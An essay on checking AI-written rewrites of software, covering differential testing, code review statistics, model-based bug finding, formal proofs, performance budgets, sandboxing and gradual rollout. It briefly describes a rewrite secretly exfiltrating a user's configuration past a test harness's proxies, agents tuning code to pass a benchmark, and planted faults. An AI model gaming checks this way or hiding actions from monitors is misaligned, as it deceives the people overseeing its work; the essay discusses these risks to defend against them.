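A rewrite that secretly uploads its user's configuration file can still print the same output as the original program. Mindstone's harness would detect the upload only if it went through one of its recording proxies. Recording at the operating-system level is harder to bypass. A harness that does this runs both programs, lists every file they open and every address they contact, and reports anything that appears only in the rewrite's list. It still covers only the runs it observes.

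Dependencies can change without affecting the output. Rust's standard library has no web client or regular-expression engine, so a Rust rewrite often relies on third-party packages where the old program used its own code. Those packages run with all of the program's permissions, and a later version of one may behave differently. A Rust package can also include a build script that runs on the developer's machine during compilation, before the harness starts. The list of new packages is usually short enough for a person to read, even when the rewrite is too long.

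### Concurrency and failure

Test harnesses mostly run one request at a time, with every outside service working. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* describes a bug that this misses. Models asked to write code that retries a failed request produced a version that waits a fixed time, then doubles the wait after each failure. This works for one client, but if many clients fail at the same moment, they also retry at the same moment and can overwhelm a recovering server. The usual fix is to add a random amount to each wait.

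Suppose an old program waits a random time between one and three seconds before retrying a failed request, and the rewrite always waits two. If the test harness uses a fake clock so that tests finish quickly, both programs appear to send the same requests and get the same answers. In use, if 1,000 clients failed at the same moment, they would retry at about 500 a second with the old program and all at once with the new one.

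A harness can cover some of these cases by causing failures on purpose. It can make a network call time out, fill the disk, or kill each program halfway through a write and compare what is left in the files. But someone has to choose which failures to cause, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Proofs have the same gap if they assume nothing fails, as Heimdall's proofs do for kernel calls.

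### Changing the code later

Comparing outputs tests only the current code, and most owners will want to change it. Suppose a function in the rewrite reads bytes from a buffer without checking the buffer's length. If every caller checks the length first, the program works on every input, so no input can expose the missing check. If someone later adds a call without checking the length, the program crashes on a short file.

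It isn't clear whether machine-written code is generally harder to change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that link AI coding tools to greater complexity and technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder), but also a controlled experiment in which developers had no extra trouble extending code written with AI. Readability may matter less if AI agents also make the later changes, but the owner then depends on those agents. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* raises this concern about proofs, because the price, availability and abilities of commercial models can change unpredictably. The concern applies equally to a program that only a model can maintain.

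### What human readers find

The most favourable evidence for reading code comes from formal inspection, a slow procedure with preparation and meetings. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that inspectors of one IBM system found 82% of all the defects anyone found in the released product. They found 38 defects per thousand lines, while unit tests found 8. The same paper cites research in which reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, and changes to the procedure hardly mattered. This is discouraging for people like Danjou, who has to review a rewrite in a language he can't write.

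Most teams now use a lighter form of review, in which a colleague reads a change before it joins the main code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a study that classified more than 1,400 changes prompted by reviewers in two open-source projects. Three quarters of the changes concerned maintainability, such as naming and structure, and one quarter concerned what the code did. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1% of review comments deal with security, and *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) notes that reviewers tend to miss buffer overflows.

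For a rewrite, these results are more encouraging than they look, because differential testing and code review tend to find different problems. Most of what reviewers find is maintainability problems, which differential testing can't detect. They find functional faults less often, but differential testing is good at finding those. Reviewers are also poor at finding security holes, so an owner shouldn't count on them to notice a timing leak.

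All this assumes that the reviewers read the code. A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached it ten months later, when AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

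| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Number of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |

The share of reviews with comments fell to 21% because there was far more code, while the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, that share is about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, roughly in line with the larger number of reviewers. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

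The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but point out that reverts don't capture maintainability or many defects. Developers usually revert a change because something visibly broke. A timing leak or a slow query on a table that is still small would not cause a revert.

Approval without comment is common elsewhere too. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7% of pull requests had no comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. A company's statement that people approved every change therefore means little unless the company also says how much they read.

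### What a model finds by reading

Models judge equivalence unreliably in large programs, but they are good at finding individual faults, especially when they can run the code to confirm them. The best comparison with fuzzing is *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's security team Project Zero. Groß counted the vulnerabilities that two automatic systems, Fuzzilli and BigSleep, found in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, from April to September 2026. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer for JavaScript engines. BigSleep uses a language model to read new code changes once a day and writes a test case for any bug it finds.

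BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli 37, with an overlap of 25%. Before filtering, Fuzzilli had 178 reports labelled as vulnerabilities and BigSleep had 95, but many were duplicates or needed no fix. The records tend to understate the overlap, and in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Groß estimated it at about 60%. With either figure, each system finds many faults that the other misses, so he recommends using both. He doesn't compare their costs.

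Mozilla had a similar experience with Firefox. Its post *The zero-days are numbered* says that fuzzers cover some parts of the browser much better than others, and that human experts find what fuzzers miss largely by reasoning through the source. Mozilla used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to do this and fixed 271 vulnerabilities as a result. According to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), one of the published bugs was in code that researchers inside and outside the company had already fuzzed extensively.

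Logic bugs, where a program does the wrong thing without an obvious failure, are closer to the faults in a rewrite than vulnerabilities are. Vulnerabilities often cause a crash, which makes them easy to confirm. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 logic bugs from four open-source projects, including SQLite. A bug counted as found only if the model supplied an input on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different outputs. Given only the source code, the model found 11 bugs by reviewing it, while fuzzing with the model's help found none. When the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow, it found 20 by review.

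Some of this success may come from memorised training data. The later Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs without the hint, but only five of the nine that no model recognised when asked about them without the code. Five out of nine is the better guide for a new rewrite, whose bugs are not in any training data, though the sample is very small.

*The Bug That Shipped* reports an even stronger effect of asking a specific question. Five models wrote code for ten situations that often cause failures in production, then reviewed their own work, in more than 3,000 trials overall. They caught the critical problem 13% of the time in a general review and every time when asked what could break in production. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called the retry code at once, they worked out the whole failure and recommended random waits.

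It is better for an owner to ask a model separate questions about the rewrite's running time on large inputs, branches that depend on secrets, new network connections, simultaneous requests and failed calls than to ask for a general review. This approach can still miss problems that nobody thinks to ask about.

Several models are better than one for finding flaws in code, as they are for writing it. The security firm Echo gave three models the same three software packages to examine. Of the 121 potential flaws reported, only one was found by all three models, and 100 came from a single model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. Each model ran only once, so some of the disagreement may be chance, and not all the reported flaws were real.

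People still have to judge the results. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that external firms reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview had found in open-source projects, and that 90.8% of those reviewed were real. The firms probably didn't receive a random sample, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. Mythos was much worse at judging severity. It had rated eight of the 27 flaws with an official identifier as critical, and only one kept that rating. One of the other seven required an attacker who already held a privileged internal credential. How serious such a flaw is depends on how people install and use the software, which a reader can't easily learn from the source code.

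### Three positions on reading

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that "human code review is redundant and should be replaced by agent-driven verification". Some companies already work this way. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) reports that at StrongDM, which makes security software, people write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores, while agents write and ship the code. Mindstone says of its half-million-line system that "you can't eyeball it".

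The best argument for this position is that human review often doesn't really happen. Monperrus says that human reviewers of machine-written code approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, and the figures from He and colleagues suggest that much review is heading that way. An agent can read every file, run the tests and try a repair at any hour. If a company requires human approval but gives reviewers no time to read the code, the requirement delays the work without making it safer.

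Monperrus presents no new experiment, and some of his claims are too strong. He calls reviews by agents deterministic, although o4-mini changed its answer on 18% of the program pairs that Sun and colleagues gave it repeatedly. The SQLite rewrite also shows that passing a test suite gives little assurance when nobody has decided to measure speed. Monperrus's position is less radical than his title, since he keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

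Supporters of formal methods think that neither tests nor reviewers are good enough. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks. He objects that AI can't yet prove the compiler correct and that "No one is formally verifying the result." Zoe Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes the goal as a system in which "The LLM is not trusted. Only the mathematics matters." The user would have to trust only the specification and the proof checker.

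Hardly anyone reads the machine code that a compiler produces, and enthusiasts for AI coding sometimes say that source code will go unread too. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) replies that people can ignore a compiler's output because compilers preserve a program's meaning, which a language model does not guarantee. A proof of equivalence for each rewrite would provide that guarantee.

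Developers are also using proofs to check more ordinary software. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries don't crash under stated conditions. The work produced about 180 million lines of proof, which only a machine could check, and exposed hundreds of bugs. Triggering one of them required an input of almost 64 megabytes, which a fuzzer would be unlikely to try. The blockchain developer Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction the company's system accepts can pay its fees. Category's engineers spent four person-weeks on the proof in 2025 and now think agents could do more than 95% of it.

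The main objection to proof is that it covers only the property somebody stated. The slow query planner would pass a proof that two programs return the same rows, and the code with the timing leak would pass a proof that they accept the same tags. Proofs can also cover limits on running time or the absence of secret-dependent branches, but someone has to know that these matter. Anthropic says much the same about its libraries, whose guarantees hold only for single-threaded programs in a simulated environment. Proof is the best way to establish equivalence where it is practical, but it can't replace the other checks.

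The third view is that people have to understand at least the important parts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless" and proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. Danjou, who read every change in his port, says that testing and reading "are the work now".

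This position is strongest for problems nobody has thought to measure. Somebody has to define a check in advance, while a reader may notice something odd and ask about it, like the developer at Anthropic who rejected the copied tool description. Bodkin and colleagues write about AI research rather than rewrites, and they haven't yet shown that their audits prevent faults. But auditing a few samples takes little work and would show whether anybody at a company could repair the new program in an emergency.

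Reading the risky parts of a rewrite works best after measurement has helped identify them, because some are hard to spot. In Bun, the `unsafe` blocks are an obvious choice. Reading their 27,000 lines at 500 lines an hour would take about 54 hours, which is reasonable for a program with millions of users. But the SQLite rewrite's worst fault was in a short, ordinary function that compares column names, which nobody would have listed as risky.

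### Measures that cover part of the gap

**A performance budget** limits the time and memory a rewrite may use, and the harness fails any rewrite that exceeds it. The limit can be relative to the reference, such as no more than twice its time on the same input. Testing several input sizes is important because it shows how the work grows. When a table grows from 100 rows to 10,000, a tree search goes from about 7 steps to 14, while a full scan goes from 100 to 10,000. A limit on this growth would have exposed the faulty planner even on a very fast computer. Counting steps or instructions gives steadier results than measuring time on a busy machine.

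Agents can tune code to a budget just as they can to a test. *The benchmarkpocalypse* describes a machine-written regular-expression library and observes that tailoring software to one benchmark used to require rare expertise but now takes a few minutes of typing. The harness should therefore measure some workloads the agent has never seen.

**Restricted permissions** limit what the rewrite can do, whatever its code contains. The operating system can deny network access to a program that only converts images, and can restrict a program that needs the network to a list of permitted addresses. Such limits work even against faults that nobody has found. When Mozilla's agents looked for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, they repeatedly tried a technique that outside researchers had used successfully in earlier years. A previous change to the browser's design blocked every attempt, according to Help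 Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026). Permissions can't stop a program from misusing access that it needs, such as a payment service's ability to send money.

**Static analysis** examines code without running it, so it can cover branches that no test reaches. Tools can list new dependencies, find unused code, flag overly complex functions, and trace whether a secret value affects a branch. They are fast, but they find only the patterns their developers anticipated, and they raise false alarms. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that one tool detected only about 16% of the issues that people found by reading. An owner can use such tools to narrow down what a person has to read.

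**Gradual rollout** sends a small share of real users to the new version while the old one stays available. Danjou's tool used the Rust version of a command if there was one and otherwise fell back to Python. A service can instead send 1% of its requests to the rewrite, monitor errors, response times and memory use, and gradually increase the share. This tests the rewrite under real load, with real failures and simultaneous requests, which are hard to imitate in a test harness.

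The share of requests determines how soon a fault appears. If a service handles a million requests a day, a 1% share is 10,000, so a fault that affects one request in 10,000 would appear about once a day, with a 5% chance of not appearing in three days. A memory leak that takes two weeks to fill the machine needs a two-week trial, whatever the share.

Returning to the old version is easy only if it can still read the data. If the rewrite stores records in a new format, the old program may fail on everything written since the switch. Until the trial ends, the rewrite should keep the old format and the old version should keep receiving security fixes. The owner should also practise switching back before it becomes necessary. Rollout doesn't protect against a timing leak or a planted fault, because neither shows up in the error rate until an attacker uses it, and perhaps not even then.
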